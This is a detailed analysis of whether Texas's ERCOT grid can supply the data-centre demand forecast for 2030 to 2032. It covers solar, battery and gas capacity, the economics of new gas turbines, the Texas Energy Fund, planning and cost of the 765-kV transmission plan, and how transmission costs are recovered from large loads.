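Texas regulators told state senators in July that solar and batteries would help meet the demand expected in 2032, but that the state also needs more gas plants for the hours after sunset. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, asked for "a balanced mix of resources".

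Much of this disagreement is about how long batteries will have to run. The batteries with signed agreements due by 2030 total 21.2 GW. Batteries in ERCOT's queue average 2.4 hours at full power, so these would deliver about 51 GWh on a full charge. That is enough to support 12.7 GW of extra demand if the grid is short of power only from 7 pm to 11 pm, but only 3.6 GW if it is short for the full fourteen hours of the earlier example.

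Four hours is the better assumption for an ordinary summer night, because demand falls steeply after midnight and plants that ran at full capacity at 8 pm then have some to spare. But data centres' constant demand adds as much load at 3 am as at 8 pm. Enough new data centres would use up the spare overnight capacity, and the batteries would then have to last until morning.

How fast solar is built matters just as much. Based on the 1 GW example, 7.6 GW of new solar a year can supply about 1.7 GW of constant demand, given enough batteries, and 16 GW a year can supply 3.6 GW. Either rate of building would have covered, or nearly covered, the rise in peak demand since 2023. ERCOT's chief executive expects the peak to rise by an average of 14 GW a year until 2032, and the preliminary forecast implies 46 GW a year. Solar and batteries could supply most of the growth in demand only if it is far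 slower than either projection.

Existing plants would supply some of the new demand at night, and wind would help too. Projects that have signed agreements and are due by 2030 include 26.2 GW of solar and 8.3 GW of wind, which together would generate about 9.3 GW on average over a year. This is roughly a third of the 29 GW by which Ascend Analytics expects peak demand to grow by 2030. The share would rise if more developers sign agreements in time and avoid the delays of the past two years.

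A long freeze is the hardest case for any plan based on solar, wind and batteries. Experts interviewed for *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell, 2026) named prolonged Arctic cold combined with winter storms as the biggest risk to the grid. Jankowski reported that ERCOT put the risk of rolling blackouts in January 2027 at nearly 25% if a storm like the one in 2021 coincided with demand as high as the summer's record. That demand would be far above any winter peak so far, but a few years of data centre growth could easily make up the difference.

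## What gas and other dispatchable plants can supply

Grid operators can call on gas, coal and nuclear plants at any hour, and these plants can run for days if they have fuel. ERCOT and the PUCT want more of these dispatchable plants, mostly gas, to supply data centres after sunset and in calm weather. In July 2026, Vegas told state senators that large projects would add at least 65 GW of demand by 2032 and that reliability could suffer unless the mix of power plants changed (Webb, 2026, *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*). By October, Texas had signed loans for about 5.4 GW of new gas plants, most due in 2028 or 2029.

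### Calm evenings

For 7 pm on the highest-demand day of November 2026, ERCOT expects demand of 65,446 MW, nothing from solar farms and 16,691 MW from wind in typical conditions. Gas, coal and nuclear plants make up 46% of installed capacity but 74% of the capacity available at that hour, before allowing for outages. Many owners do their repairs in November, and ERCOT expects 22,108 MW of these plants to be out of service, which lowers their share to 66%.

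As in October, low wind is the main risk. In one case out of twenty, it would cut reserves from 14.3 GW to 2.1 GW or less. Emergency measures would add 2.6 GW. ERCOT considers rotating outages a risk when reserves fall below 1.5 GW, so if they fell to 2.1 GW, the grid would have about 3.2 GW to spare after the emergency measures. Three or four large data centres could use that up if they opened without new supply.

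Batteries could cover the first few hours of a calm night. A gas plant can keep running until the wind returns, although a severe freeze can disable many gas plants at once, as one did in 2021.

### The plants Texas already has

The table gives ERCOT's figures for November. The last column is before outages.

| Type | Installed (MW) | Expected to be available at 7 pm (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined-cycle | 46,853 | 35,727 |
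| Gas, combustion turbines | 11,148 | 8,585 |
| Gas, steam turbines | 10,196 | 9,824 |
| Gas, piston engines | 1,297 | 1,128 |
| Coal | 13,705 | 12,718 |
| Nuclear | 5,268 | 5,064 |

A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. It needs less fuel per megawatt-hour than a combustion turbine on its own, but it costs more to build and takes longer to start.

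Only about 55 GW of the 69 GW of installed gas capacity is available to the grid, before accounting for breakdowns. Some plants are on industrial sites and export only the power the site doesn't need, and a few can switch to a neighbouring grid. Counting all the installed capacity would overstate the supply by about a quarter.

Nine units that opened between 1977 and 1988 provide 6,900 MW, half of the state's coal capacity. San Antonio's city-owned utility decided in 2023 to close a 560 MW coal unit by 2028 and to convert its only other coal unit to gas. Owners may postpone such closures if they expect data centres to push up prices. Coal units also break down, and the 933 MW unit at Sandy Creek was still on a long outage in ERCOT's November outlook.

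Few large gas plants have opened in Texas recently, and most additions have been small units that can start quickly. According to Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis*, the number of gas turbines reporting performance data in the state rose from 134 in 2023 to 146 in 2025, and the number of piston engines rose from 42 to 52, while the number of combined-cycle blocks fell from 18 to 17.

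The Texas Public Policy Foundation argues that the state has about as much dispatchable capacity as it had in 2021, Texas Scorecard reported, but that is true only if batteries are excluded. ERCOT counts batteries as dispatchable, and the state has added at least 16 GW of them since 2023. The foundation's definition is more useful for assessing supply during a three-day freeze, and ERCOT's is more useful for a summer evening.

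### Gas projects in the queue

Developers have responded to the demand forecasts by asking to connect far more gas plants. Requests rose from 26 GW in October 2024 to 48 GW a year later, according to Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*. By August 2026 there were 137 gas projects totalling 76.7 GW, according to DC Hub, a website that republishes connection-queue data.

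If developers built all the gas projects in the queue, they would more than double the gas fleet, but a place in the queue doesn't mean a developer has a turbine, a permit or the money. The state's loan programme gives a better idea of how many projects are close to construction, although some developers build without a loan. By October 2026 it had signed loans for 5.4 GW, or 7% of the gas capacity in the queue. In June, five more applications totalling 2,356 MW were pending, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan For 860 MW* (2026).

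### Turbines, costs, workers and fuel

Wilden reported that Ascend Analytics blames the slow pace of building on a shortage of gas turbines, long development times and delays in connecting plants. Only a few companies make the largest turbines, and developers in Texas compete for them with buyers around the world. The state-backed plants due in 2028 presumably have their turbines on order already, but a developer who starts now has to wait behind existing orders.

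Three projects with state loans give an idea of the cost:

- Calpine's Pin Oak Creek plant has a capacity of 460 MW and a cost of $464 million, according to KSST Radio's *Abbott Announces $278 Million Loan for Freestone County Power Plant* (2025). That is about $1,010 per kilowatt (kW).
- NRG's Cedar Bayou plant costs $936 million for 721 MW, according to Particle.news' *Texas Approves $562 Million Loan for NRG’s 721-MW Cedar Bayou Gas Plant*, or about $1,300 per kW.
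- Rayburn Electric Cooperative expects to pay up to $685 million for 570 MW, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan For 570 MW*, or about $1,200 per kW.

The next plants may cost considerably more, since these developers probably agreed prices before the worst of the shortage. ERCOT is updating its estimate of what a new plant costs, based on General Electric's 7HA.03 turbine. According to Hanson and colleagues, the study will assume "a return to normal turbine market conditions". That is reasonable for a long-term estimate, but developers who order turbines during a shortage have to pay the higher price.

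Gas plants also need electricians, welders and pipefitters, who are in demand at data centres and gas-export terminals. Fuel supply depends on the site. A 1 GW plant that burns 9 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for a combustion turbine, uses about 210 million cubic feet a day at full output. It needs a pipeline that can deliver gas at that rate on the coldest morning of the year, when homes also need it. Almost half the capacity with state loans is in Ward and Reeves counties, in the Permian Basin, which is close to gas supplies but far from most of the state's electricity customers.

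### Supplying 1 GW from gas turbines

Suppose the 1 GW data centre from the earlier examples gets all its power from large combustion turbines. One such turbine, the 7HA.03, can produce roughly 430 MW in mild weather, so assume each produces 400 MW on a hot day. Assume also that each costs $1,200 per kW, or $480 million, and is out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Turbines | Capacity on a hot day (MW) | Cost ($ billion) | Share of the time with at least 1,000 MW |
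|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.44 | 73% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1.92 | 95% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.40 | 99% |

Three turbines have enough capacity when all of them are running, but if one breaks down, the other two can supply only 800 MW. A data centre with no grid connection would therefore need five turbines to have full power 99% of the time, and even then it would be short of power for about three days a year.

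On the grid, three turbines are about enough, because other plants can make up the shortfall when one fails. The three turbines supply 1,080 MW on average after outages. ERCOT's provisional summer target of a 22% reserve margin implies almost the same number of turbines, since 1,000 MW of demand would need 1,220 MW of counted supply. Connecting to the grid therefore saves two turbines, or about $960 million. The saving is smaller in November, when ERCOT expects about 30% of available gas, coal and nuclear capacity to be out, because three turbines would supply 840 MW on average at that outage rate.

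The opening date depends mainly on the wait for turbines. If the developer orders them in December 2026, waits four years for delivery and needs another 18 months to install and test them, the plant would open in mid-2032. With a two-year wait, it would open in mid-2030. Meeting all 65 GW of demand that Vegas expects from large projects with plants like this would take 195 turbines and about $94 billion.

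### Whether an investor would build the plant

Because Texas has no capacity market, a new gas plant relies heavily on a few hours of very high prices for revenue. Ascend Analytics' *Can ERCOT's Energy Supply Keep Pace with Soaring Demand Appetite?* (2026) estimates that a plant could earn more than $180 per kW of capacity from prices above $500 per MWh in 2023, but less than $10 by 2025. ERCOT also has no required reserve margin and has generally operated with smaller reserves than grids that do, according to ERCOT's slides on market changes (2025).

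Suppose ordinary sales earn the plant $40 per kW each year after fuel costs. A tight year like 2023 adds $180, and a slack year adds nothing. The owner borrows 60% of the construction cost over 20 years and wants a 12% return on the other 40%. The table shows how often tight years would have to occur for the owner to break even, with a private loan at 7% or a state loan at 3%. It leaves out taxes and maintenance.

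| Construction cost per kW | Interest rate | Annual cost per kW | Share of years that must be tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 7% | $132 | 51% |
| $1,200 | 3% | $113 | 40% |
| $2,000 | 7% | $220 | 100% |
| $2,000 | 3% | $188 | 82% |

A plant with a private loan needs about every other year to be like 2023 if it costs $1,200 per kW to build, and every year if it costs $2,000.

An inflated demand forecast makes it harder for investors to decide whether to build. An investor who believed the preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW would expect supply to be tight every year. The three-turbine plant, built for $1,200 per kW with a private loan, would appear to earn about $105 million a year more than it costs. If only one year in four were tight, it would lose about $57 million a year. Investors who know this will discount the forecast, and the more ERCOT's own officials doubt it, the less likely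 anyone is to build because of it. A real shortage also becomes harder to spot, because the official figures would show a shortage whether or not one was coming.

If many companies trust the demand forecast and build power plants at once, the added supply can prevent the high prices they were counting on. Something similar happened after 2023, when solar farms and batteries opened faster than demand grew.

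Investors can also look at forward prices, which buyers and sellers agree on now for power delivered later, but these have been misleading too. In both 2024 and 2025, forward prices for summer power were two to three times the eventual selling price, according to Ascend Analytics. A plant owner could have made money by selling forward, but would have had to buy replacement power if the plant broke down. If a 400 MW turbine fails for five hours while the price is at the cap of $5,000 per MWh, replacing output that has already been sold costs the owner $10 million.

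Forward electricity prices have fallen a lot since the start of 2026. Most of the drop came from cheaper gas, which also lowers a plant's fuel bill, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean traders expect fewer shortages. In Ascend's view, traders still expect more shortages than current reserves justify.

A long-term contract with a data centre would remove much of this risk, since the plant would no longer depend on high prices. But a data centre developer can't easily promise to buy power for 20 years before it has a tenant. The power company also needs to secure a turbine before it can promise a delivery date.

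### The Texas Energy Fund

Texas created the Texas Energy Fund in 2023 to get more gas plants built. Supporters argued that cheap financing would attract investors put off by unstable revenue, according to Latitude Media's *How the data center boom brought down the Texas Energy Fund*. The fund lends up to 60% of a plant's cost for 20 years at 3% interest. It had $7.2 billion for loans and bonus grants, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ $7.2 billion loan program for gas power plants* (2025).

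In one week in spring 2025, Constellation and WattBridge withdrew almost 2 GW of projects from the loan programme, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Constellation was worried about an air permit, while WattBridge said the programme added risks and costs. By then, almost a third of the projects that the PUCT had invited into detailed review had dropped out, and analysts at Citigroup said the fund was "falling apart". Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, also pointed to low power prices, saying that companies struggle to build plants when power sells for nothing or less, according to Energy Connects' *Texas Attempt to Kickstart New Gas-Fired Power Is Stumbling*.

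In June 2025, 14 applications to the Texas Energy Fund, for about 7.3 GW, were still under review, according to a news story reposted on Stephen Heins's blog. More projects later left the loan program, including two that RTO Insider's *2 More Projects Fall out of TEF Loan Program* describes as part of the original list. By late August the fund had approved only two loans. The Public Utility Commission of Texas then gave at least ten projects more time to meet a deadline at the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *The Texas Energy Fund's first projects are coming online*.

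The fund has made more progress since then. Vistra signed a loan in June 2026 for two new units in Ward County. The ninth loan, for the Pecos plant in Reeves County, followed in October, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan for 452 MW* (2026). The nine projects total 5,446 MW, according to WBAP's *Texas Energy Fund Buildout Tops 5,400 MW With New Pecos Power Plant* (2026).

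The next table groups eight of the nine plants by planned opening date, leaving out a 122 MW plant for Kerrville's public utility. Several dates come from announcements by the Office of the Texas Governor, including *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan To 1,350 MW* (2025) and the notices of the 721 MW and 455 MW loans.

| Planned opening | Projects | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| By summer 2026 | TH Wharton, Pin Oak Creek | 916 |
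| 2027 | Pecos | 452 |
| 2028 | Cedar Bayou, a second NRG plant near Houston, Rayburn, Vistra's Permian Basin units | 2,606 |
| 2029 | Basin Ranch | 1,350 |

Webb (2026) reported in *Texas fund fuels part-time gas power plants* that the two TH Wharton units in Houston were running by June 2026. They are peaking plants, which usually run only when demand is highest. Republican lawmakers and state regulators still worried that the Texas fund might not produce enough gas generation.

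They have good reason to worry. CBS News reported that in early 2025 ERCOT tested a scenario in which the fund supported 9,720 MW of new plants. If Pecos was one of the five applications pending in June and the other four also get loans, the fund will support about 7,350 MW, or three quarters of the capacity in that scenario.

The terms of the loans help explain why they haven't attracted more projects. Annual payments on Rayburn's loan of up to $411 million are about $27.6 million at 3%, compared with $38.8 million at 7%. That saves the cooperative about $11 million a year, or roughly $20 per kW, but income from high prices fell by more than $170 per kW between 2023 and 2025. Cheap loans can make an almost profitable plant worth building, but they can't replace that much lost income. Ascend Analytics also doubts that the state has fully allowed for the risk that borrowers will default.

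### Paying plants to stand by

Texas is creating another source of income for dispatchable plants. In 2023 the legislature told ERCOT to set up the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service, which pays plants to stand ready in case demand is higher than expected or wind and solar output is lower. The law requires these plants to be able to start within two hours and run for at least four. ERCOT's board adopted the rules in June 2026 and the PUCT approved them on 9 July, according to ERCOT.

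Some generators and cooperatives voted against the rules in ERCOT's technical committee. Several wanted the service to help meet a broader reliability standard, instead of only covering day-to-day forecasting errors. They have a point about new investment, because a plant takes years to build and decades to pay for, and payments that depend on ERCOT's daily needs are hard to borrow against.

ERCOT was still working on the rules for batteries. If those rules make it easy for batteries to compete, the service will cost customers less but pay gas plants less. Most Texas batteries can't run at full power for four hours, so they might be able to offer only part of their capacity.

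Some people want a larger version of the service that would support investment directly. Ascend Analytics objects that existing plants would get most of the money. If the state paid $50 per kW a year to the 89 GW of existing gas, coal and nuclear plants and to 5 GW of new ones, it would spend $4.7 billion a year. Paying only the new plants would cost $250 million a year, but it would put existing plants at a disadvantage, and some of their owners might close them early.

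ERCOT has made another change that discourages new plants. It now buys energy and reserves together in real time, which uses existing plants more efficiently and benefits customers. But Ascend Analytics argues that prices now rise less than they used to when supply is equally tight. The change therefore reduces the high prices that used to pay for new plants, which the state is trying to attract.

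### Nuclear and geothermal plans

Texas has four nuclear reactors, which opened between 1988 and 1993. They run almost constantly, which suits data centres. But all their output already serves existing demand, so a data centre that buys power from one of them does not add to the state's supply.

The ERCOT queue contained one nuclear project, of 1.3 GW, in August 2026, according to DC Hub. The most recent large American reactors, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years to build and opened in 2023 and 2024. At that pace, a large Texas reactor started in 2028 would open in about 2038. Smaller reactors could be quicker. The chemicals company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy plan four 80 MW units at Dow's site in Seadrift and have been aiming to open them in the early 2030s. Those units would mostly serve the chemical plant, so it would be unwise to count on any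 new nuclear power for data centres before 2032.

Geothermal plants pump water through hot rock deep underground and use the heat to generate electricity. Texas has many experienced drilling crews, and a geothermal plant can run day and night. But ERCOT lists no geothermal capacity among the plants operating in November 2026. Small projects could open before 2030, but a cautious planner would count on a few hundred megawatts at most by 2032.

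### Ascend's estimate of the shortage

The consultancy Ascend Analytics finds that more than 80% of new large loads will have no matching generation by 2030. That is because it expects developers to add about 40 GW of generation by then, while customers had asked to connect about 450 GW of large loads. If each gigawatt of new generation could supply a gigawatt of demand, 91% of the requested load would have no matching generation. With twice as much new generation, the share would still be 82%.

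The finding is therefore quite safe, but mainly because the list of requests is so long. If only the 200 GW of projects in the governor's audit are serious, and they use half of what they requested, the same 40 GW of generation would cover 40% of their demand.

Ascend's forecast of a 120 GW peak in 2030 is more useful. According to Wilden, it assumes delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed loads. ERCOT applied the same percentage to officer letters in 2025, so the rate may count some late projects as failures. But 55.4% of 450 GW is about 250 GW, so the success rate alone can't explain the 120 GW forecast. Ascend must have started from a much shorter list of projects or limited demand to what new power plants could supply. Its executives named the lack of generation as the main constraint.

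The best argument against Ascend's view is how quickly Texas has recently added supply. Developers built about 34 GW of solar and batteries between the end of 2023 and mid-2026, or 13 GW a year. Adding 40 GW by the end of 2030 would take only about 9 GW a year. Solar, wind and battery projects with signed agreements already total about 56 GW. Ascend's estimate of 40 GW therefore looks too low for rated capacity, even if many of those projects fail.

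Earlier warnings also proved too pessimistic, including ERCOT's February 2025 scenario of a shortfall in summer 2026. Ascend Analytics accepts that supply has recently grown faster than demand, but attributes this partly to mild weather and the late arrival of large customers.

The fast growth came almost entirely from solar farms and batteries, which are of limited use to a data centre overnight. Gas is growing much more slowly. If 1 GW of constant demand needs about 1.2 GW of gas turbines, the nine state-backed projects can support about 4.5 GW of data centres by the end of 2029. That is about 16% of the 29 GW growth in peak demand that Ascend expects by 2030. Gas plants built without state loans will add to this, and existing plants can run for more hours at night.

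Brent Nelson, who leads market research at Ascend, expects some data centres to go elsewhere. "If there's no supply to meet new load, then that new load won't materialize," Nelson said in Latitude Media's *Is the Texas grid overestimating load growth*.

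## Planning and paying for transmission lines

A data centre can go without power even when Texas has plenty of spare generation, because the lines into its area may already be full. In February 2026 ERCOT warned that it might have to cut off customers in Far West Texas on calm nights. Five months later the grid as a whole met its record peak with more than 20,000 MW to spare.

### How a planning study works

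Engineers start with a computer model of the network. They enter the expected demand at each substation, set the output of the power plants to match it, and calculate the flow on every line. Operators can't simply choose those flows, because electricity spreads over all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths with less impedance (opposition to alternating current). One line can therefore reach its limit while a neighbouring line is only half loaded.

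The engineers then remove one line, transformer or power plant at a time and repeat the calculation. If any remaining lines overload or the voltage drops too far somewhere, the grid needs an upgrade. The engineers compare several options, such as heavier wires, equipment that supports the voltage or a new line, and recommend one.

Suppose a western area uses 5,000 MW at night and has 3,000 MW of gas plants, the largest of which is 500 MW. It imports the other 2,000 MW from the east over three identical lines that can each carry 2,000 MW. The east has 20,000 MW of spare generation.

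Together the lines can carry 6,000 MW, but only 4,000 MW if one fails. Planners also allow for the largest gas plant being out of service when that happens, which raises the west's imports to 2,500 MW. That leaves room for only 1,500 MW of new constant demand in the west, although the east could supply more than ten times as much.

| Change | Room for new demand in the west (MW) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
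| Any number of new plants in the east | 1,500 |
| 1,000 MW of solar in the west | 1,500 |
| Another 500 MW gas plant in the west | 2,000 |
| A fourth line of 2,000 MW | 3,500 |

Planning studies range from one customer to a whole region. *STEC Nueces Green Ammonia Load Interconnection Project* (Head, 2026) describes a $74 million project to fix voltage problems that would follow an outage in Nueces County, on the Gulf coast. ERCOT's *Oncor Southern DFW Load Interconnection and General Grid Strengthening RPG Project* (2026) covers about 4 GW of new load south of Dallas and Fort Worth, where ERCOT found both overloaded lines and voltage problems.

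An extreme demand forecast can make a transmission study almost meaningless. The study's model only works if supply equals demand, and Sierra Club points out that Texas has neither the plants nor the lines for 367 GW. Engineers would have to add more than 100 GW of hypothetical plants to the model, and where they put them would largely determine which lines appeared necessary.

### Power into and out of West and South Texas

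West Texas has many wind and solar farms and few large cities, so for years the main difficulty was getting power out. If too much power flows over a long distance, a fault can push the generators at the two ends out of step with each other, even when the lines aren't overheating. ERCOT therefore caps the total flow across some groups of lines below the level at which the wires would overheat.

Suppose that western wind and solar farms in the example could produce 12,000 MW at midday. The west uses 5,000 MW and can export 4,000 MW, so the other 3,000 MW is wasted. A 1,500 MW data centre would use half of that. On a calm night, the same data centre would take up all the remaining capacity on the lines into the west. Cheap midday power therefore does not mean that West Texas can supply a site around the clock.

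In February, ERCOT warned about this night-time problem. According to its letter to state representative Charlie Geren, *Permian Basin Reliability Plan and 765 kV Transmission Facilities* (2026), the whole Far West region would depend on a few local plants and limited imports when demand is high and the wind is weak. Without temporary power cuts to customers, the imported power could damage equipment. The shortage already affects oil companies. A Diamondback Energy lobbyist told the PUCT that the company takes 330 MW from the grid and generates another 80 MW itself, and that new connections take over two years (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

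South Texas also has an export limit, so ERCOT accounts for curtailed coastal wind in its monthly outlook. A planner who counts all the coastal wind as supply for Dallas will overestimate how much Dallas can use.

### Why 765 kilovolts

The largest lines in Texas have long run at 345 kilovolts (kV; 1 kV is 1,000 volts). ERCOT now wants a network at 765 kV, a voltage that other grids have used since the 1960s. For a given current, the power on a line rises in proportion to the voltage, so a 765-kV line carries 2.2 times as much. The advantage is greater over long distances, where stability sets the limit:

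P = (V² ÷ X) × sin δ

P is the power, V the voltage, X the line's impedance and δ the angle between the voltage waves at the line's two ends, which must stay well below 90 degrees. With the same impedance and angle, the 765-kV line carries (765 ÷ 345)², or 4.9, times as much power as a 345-kV line.

ERCOT's chief operating officer told state senators that, over distances of more than 100 miles, one 765-kV line on a strip of land 200 feet wide can replace 345-kV lines on five strips with a combined width of 750 feet (Rickerson, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The 765-kV line also loses less energy, because it needs only 45% of the current to deliver the same power as a 345-kV line. Losses are proportional to the square of the current, so they fall by about 80% if the wires have the same resistance.

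However, a single large line adds less than its full capacity, because the grid has to keep working if that line fails. Suppose planners add one 10,000 MW line to the three 2,000 MW lines in the example, and that power divides in proportion to capacity. The secure limit is then 6,000 MW, the capacity left if the large line fails, which is the same as with a fourth 2,000 MW line. With two large lines the limit is 16,000 MW, and with three it is 26,000 MW. Dropping one path from a plan can therefore greatly reduce the secure limit.

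ERCOT also studied a plan that used only 345-kV lines and relied on rebuilding existing ones. Crews can rebuild a line fastest when it is out of service for months, but ERCOT says it can no longer approve such long outages in West Texas because customers there need the lines. Crews would have to work a day at a time or on live wires. That difficulty is a strong practical argument for new lines, though it doesn't show how many Texas needs.

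### Routes, costs and approvals

The 2023 law that changed ERCOT's load forecasting also required a transmission plan for the Permian Basin, which ERCOT published in July 2024. In April 2025 the PUCT chose 765 kV for the plan's three import paths, according to ERCOT's *2025 Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025). By then, ERCOT had proposed extending the network across the rest of the state, and its board endorsed the remaining parts in December 2025.

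| Project | Route | Length (miles) | Cost ($ billion) | Planned opening | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Permian path | Somervell County, southwest of Fort Worth, to the Permian | 424 | 3.95 | 2028 and 2029 | Approved 28 August 2026 |
| Middle Permian path | North of Austin to Pecos | 199 to San Angelo area, then on to Pecos | – | – | Judges advised rejection; PUCT decision due by 22 September 2026 |
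| Southern Permian path | San Antonio to near Fort Stockton | About 370 | – | – | Final order 18 September 2026 |
| Eastern Backbone | Eastern half of the state | – | 9.38 | 2030 to 2032 | Endorsed by ERCOT's board |
| Euclid addition | Central Texas and Houston area | 131 | 1.83 | June 2031 | Endorsed by ERCOT's technical committee in May 2026 |

The figures for the northern path come from WBAP's *Texas Regulators Approve 424 Miles Of Power Lines Despite Calls To Wait* (2026), and the dates come from Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Approves First 765-kV Lines Despite Opposition*. Texas Scorecard's *Public Utility Commissioners Deny Request for Hearing on Extra-High-Voltage Routes* describes the middle path, and AEP Transmission's *Howard* describes the southern one. The last two rows come from ERCOT's *AEP Texas, CPS Energy, Oncor and CNP Texas 765-kV STEP Eastern Backbone* (2025) and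 *LCRA TSC and CEHE Euclid 765-kV Substation and Transmission Line Addition* (2026).

The approved northern lines cost about $9.3 million a mile. Life:Powered (2026), an energy programme that opposes much of this spending, puts the whole Permian plan at nearly $14 billion and the 765-kV lines in the eastern half of the state at more than $18 billion.

Opposition grew after December 2025, when landowners received letters about routes across their property. Some said they had only 21 days to respond. Charles Schwertner, chair of the Senate's business committee, urged the PUCT to deny the applications until legislators could reform the process in 2027. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, argued that the 2023 law never mentions 765-kV lines. Oil companies and manufacturers wanted the lines built. The commissioners approved the northern path in 14 minutes, with no substantive discussion of whether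 Texas needed it, according to *PUC Approves Dinosaur and Drill Hole 765kV CCN Applications* (2026) in the San Saba News, a local newspaper on the middle route.

### The forecast that justified the lines

ERCOT based the Permian plan on regional demand of 23,659 MW in 2030 and 26,400 MW in 2038. Demand would reach almost 90% of the 2038 level by 2030, and the preliminary 2026 forecast is front-loaded in the same way. For the statewide plan, ERCOT assumed demand of about 150 GW in 2030. The next year's plan assumed about 159 GW in 2031.

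None of these studies relied on the 367,790 MW forecast, so its weaknesses don't by themselves undermine the case for the lines. ERCOT also tested a lower demand figure of about 125 GW for 2030 and found that it would still need the entire 765-kV plan by then. This is the best evidence that a moderate cut to the forecast would not change that case.

But even the lower case, 125 GW in 2030, needs at least 15 GW of new large loads, because in August 2026 ERCOT expected only about 110 GW from ordinary and medium-sized customers in 2032. Ascend Analytics expects a total of about 120 GW in 2030. Geren had asked whether the need for the lines depended on data centres, and ERCOT replied with demand totals but no direct answer. A study at 110 or 115 GW would have answered the question. If demand reaches 125 GW in 2032 instead of 2030, Texas may still need the lines, but it could build some of them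 later, after learning which data centres open.

Administrative law judges, who hear the evidence and advise the PUCT, disagreed about whether the same plan proved that the Permian lines were needed. The judges for the northern and southern paths accepted it as proof, but those for the middle path did not. They called ERCOT's forecast overstated and unsubstantiated, doubted that the line's eastern end had enough power to send west, and thought new gas plants in the Permian might make the line unnecessary. Oncor and its partner, LCRA, formally objected, as San Saba News' *Oncor & LCRA Exceptions to Bell County East 765kV Proposal for Decision* reports.

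ERCOT's 2025 plan already included 17 state-financed gas units at six sites in the West zone. ERCOT accepts that more plants would change some parts of the plan, but says a region with as much demand as a large city still needs strong lines to keep its voltage and frequency stable. In *An Economic Assessment of the 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan*, Bennett prefers building gas plants near demand and estimates that the 765-kV lines would save at most 2% of spending on new generation and transmission through 2038. That estimate weakens the claim that the lines will pay for themselves, but it is less relevant to whether Midland would have enough power on a night with little wind when several local plants have failed.

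More than 600 studies for individual data centres and other large loads assume that the 765-kV network will exist. ERCOT says that delaying or denying any part of the statewide plan would invalidate all of them and disrupt Batch Zero. This is a good reason to avoid a late reversal, but it is not evidence that the original forecast was right. The process is also somewhat circular, because the Permian projects that helped to justify the lines automatically count as Base Load in Batch Zero and so will raise the next official forecast.

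### Lines take longer than the sites they serve

A large data centre usually takes about two years to build and a solar farm one to two, not counting permits and grid studies. The northern Permian path will take five or six years from the 2023 law to its planned opening, and planning and approval took up more than half of that time. The Eastern Backbone will take at least five years from the plan that proposed it.

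If a developer starts building a data centre in January 2027, it could be ready in early 2029. A major transmission line first proposed in January 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032 at the Permian pace. To have the line ready on time, planners would have to propose it two or three years before the developer starts, when there may be no contract or even a developer. Smaller projects have the same difficulty. South Texas Electric Cooperative submitted the Nueces project in June 2025 for completion in June 2027, and ERCOT was still reviewing it in March 2026.

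ERCOT normally looks about six years ahead for such lines in its annual regional plan. In June 2026 the PUCT let ERCOT skip that year's plan in favour of Batch Zero, which ERCOT expected to give comparable results. A smaller study could meet national reliability requirements. Skipping the plan was sensible at the time, since two large studies with different lists of data centres would have wasted effort. But the governor's audit has since delayed Batch Zero, so Texas now has neither a 2026 regional plan nor its replacement. The December 2025 plan, with its 159 GW forecast, remains the latest complete one.

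ERCOT has also suggested permanently combining its regional plan, its reviews of individual line projects and its batch studies in one 18-month cycle. They now run in parallel, with different assumptions and dates. The combined cycle would end in a five-year plan, with a new batch of large loads each year. The board could consider the rules in February 2027.

A single set of assumptions should prevent a lot of repeated work. But a new 18-month cycle starts every year, six months before the previous one ends, so ERCOT would have to assume what the earlier cycle will decide. A shorter planning stage also doesn't help much if landowners and legislators win more time for hearings.

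### Who pays, and who can avoid paying

All ERCOT customers pay for the transmission network at the same rate per megawatt, so a customer in Houston helps to pay for lines in the Permian. The PUCT approves each line company's annual costs, and the rate is:

Rate = approved annual cost ÷ average demand in the four 4CP intervals

In January 2026 the rate for a large customer connected to Oncor's transmission lines was $68,550 per MW a year, according to a filing by Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates, a group of electricity retailers. A data centre that draws 1,000 MW in each of the four quarter-hours that set its charge pays about $68.6 million. If it cuts its demand to 200 MW in those quarter-hours, it pays $13.7 million and saves almost $55 million. The lines still cost the same to run, so other customers make up the difference in later rates.

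Lower demand at the summer peak can postpone an upgrade. But planners size many lines for calm nights or local peaks, which 4CP does not measure. So a data centre that switches off at 6 pm in August and runs at full power at 9 pm needs almost the same network as one that never switches off.

Senate Bill 6 required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to review this method, and in June 2026 the governor ordered the commission to protect households from data centre costs. *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), which the commission proposed in July with comments due by 11 August, would replace 4CP with 12CP, which uses one half-hour peak in every month of the year. To avoid charges, a customer would have to cut demand for a total of six hours spread across the year, instead of one hour in summer.

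New large loads would lose most of that option anyway. For 20 years, each would pay for at least the peak demand in its contract, even in months when it used no electricity. Billing would start when the lines are ready, even if the data centre is not. Developers would also pay in cash for the lines and substation equipment that connect their sites.

The minimum bill would discourage developers from asking for more than they need. Connected data centres have used about half of what they requested. At the January rate, a site with a 1,000 MW contract that uses 498 MW would pay about $34 million a year for capacity it doesn't use. That charge would test whether a developer needs the capacity much better than a $100,000 study fee does. But a data centre with a fixed bill has no reason to cut its demand at the peak to save on transmission.

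The proposal also raises the question of how ERCOT's forecasts should count capacity that a customer has reserved but doesn't use, and the commission asked the public for comment. Transmission planners should probably count most of it, since the customer has paid for the right to use it, but counting all of it in supply studies would exaggerate the need for power plants.

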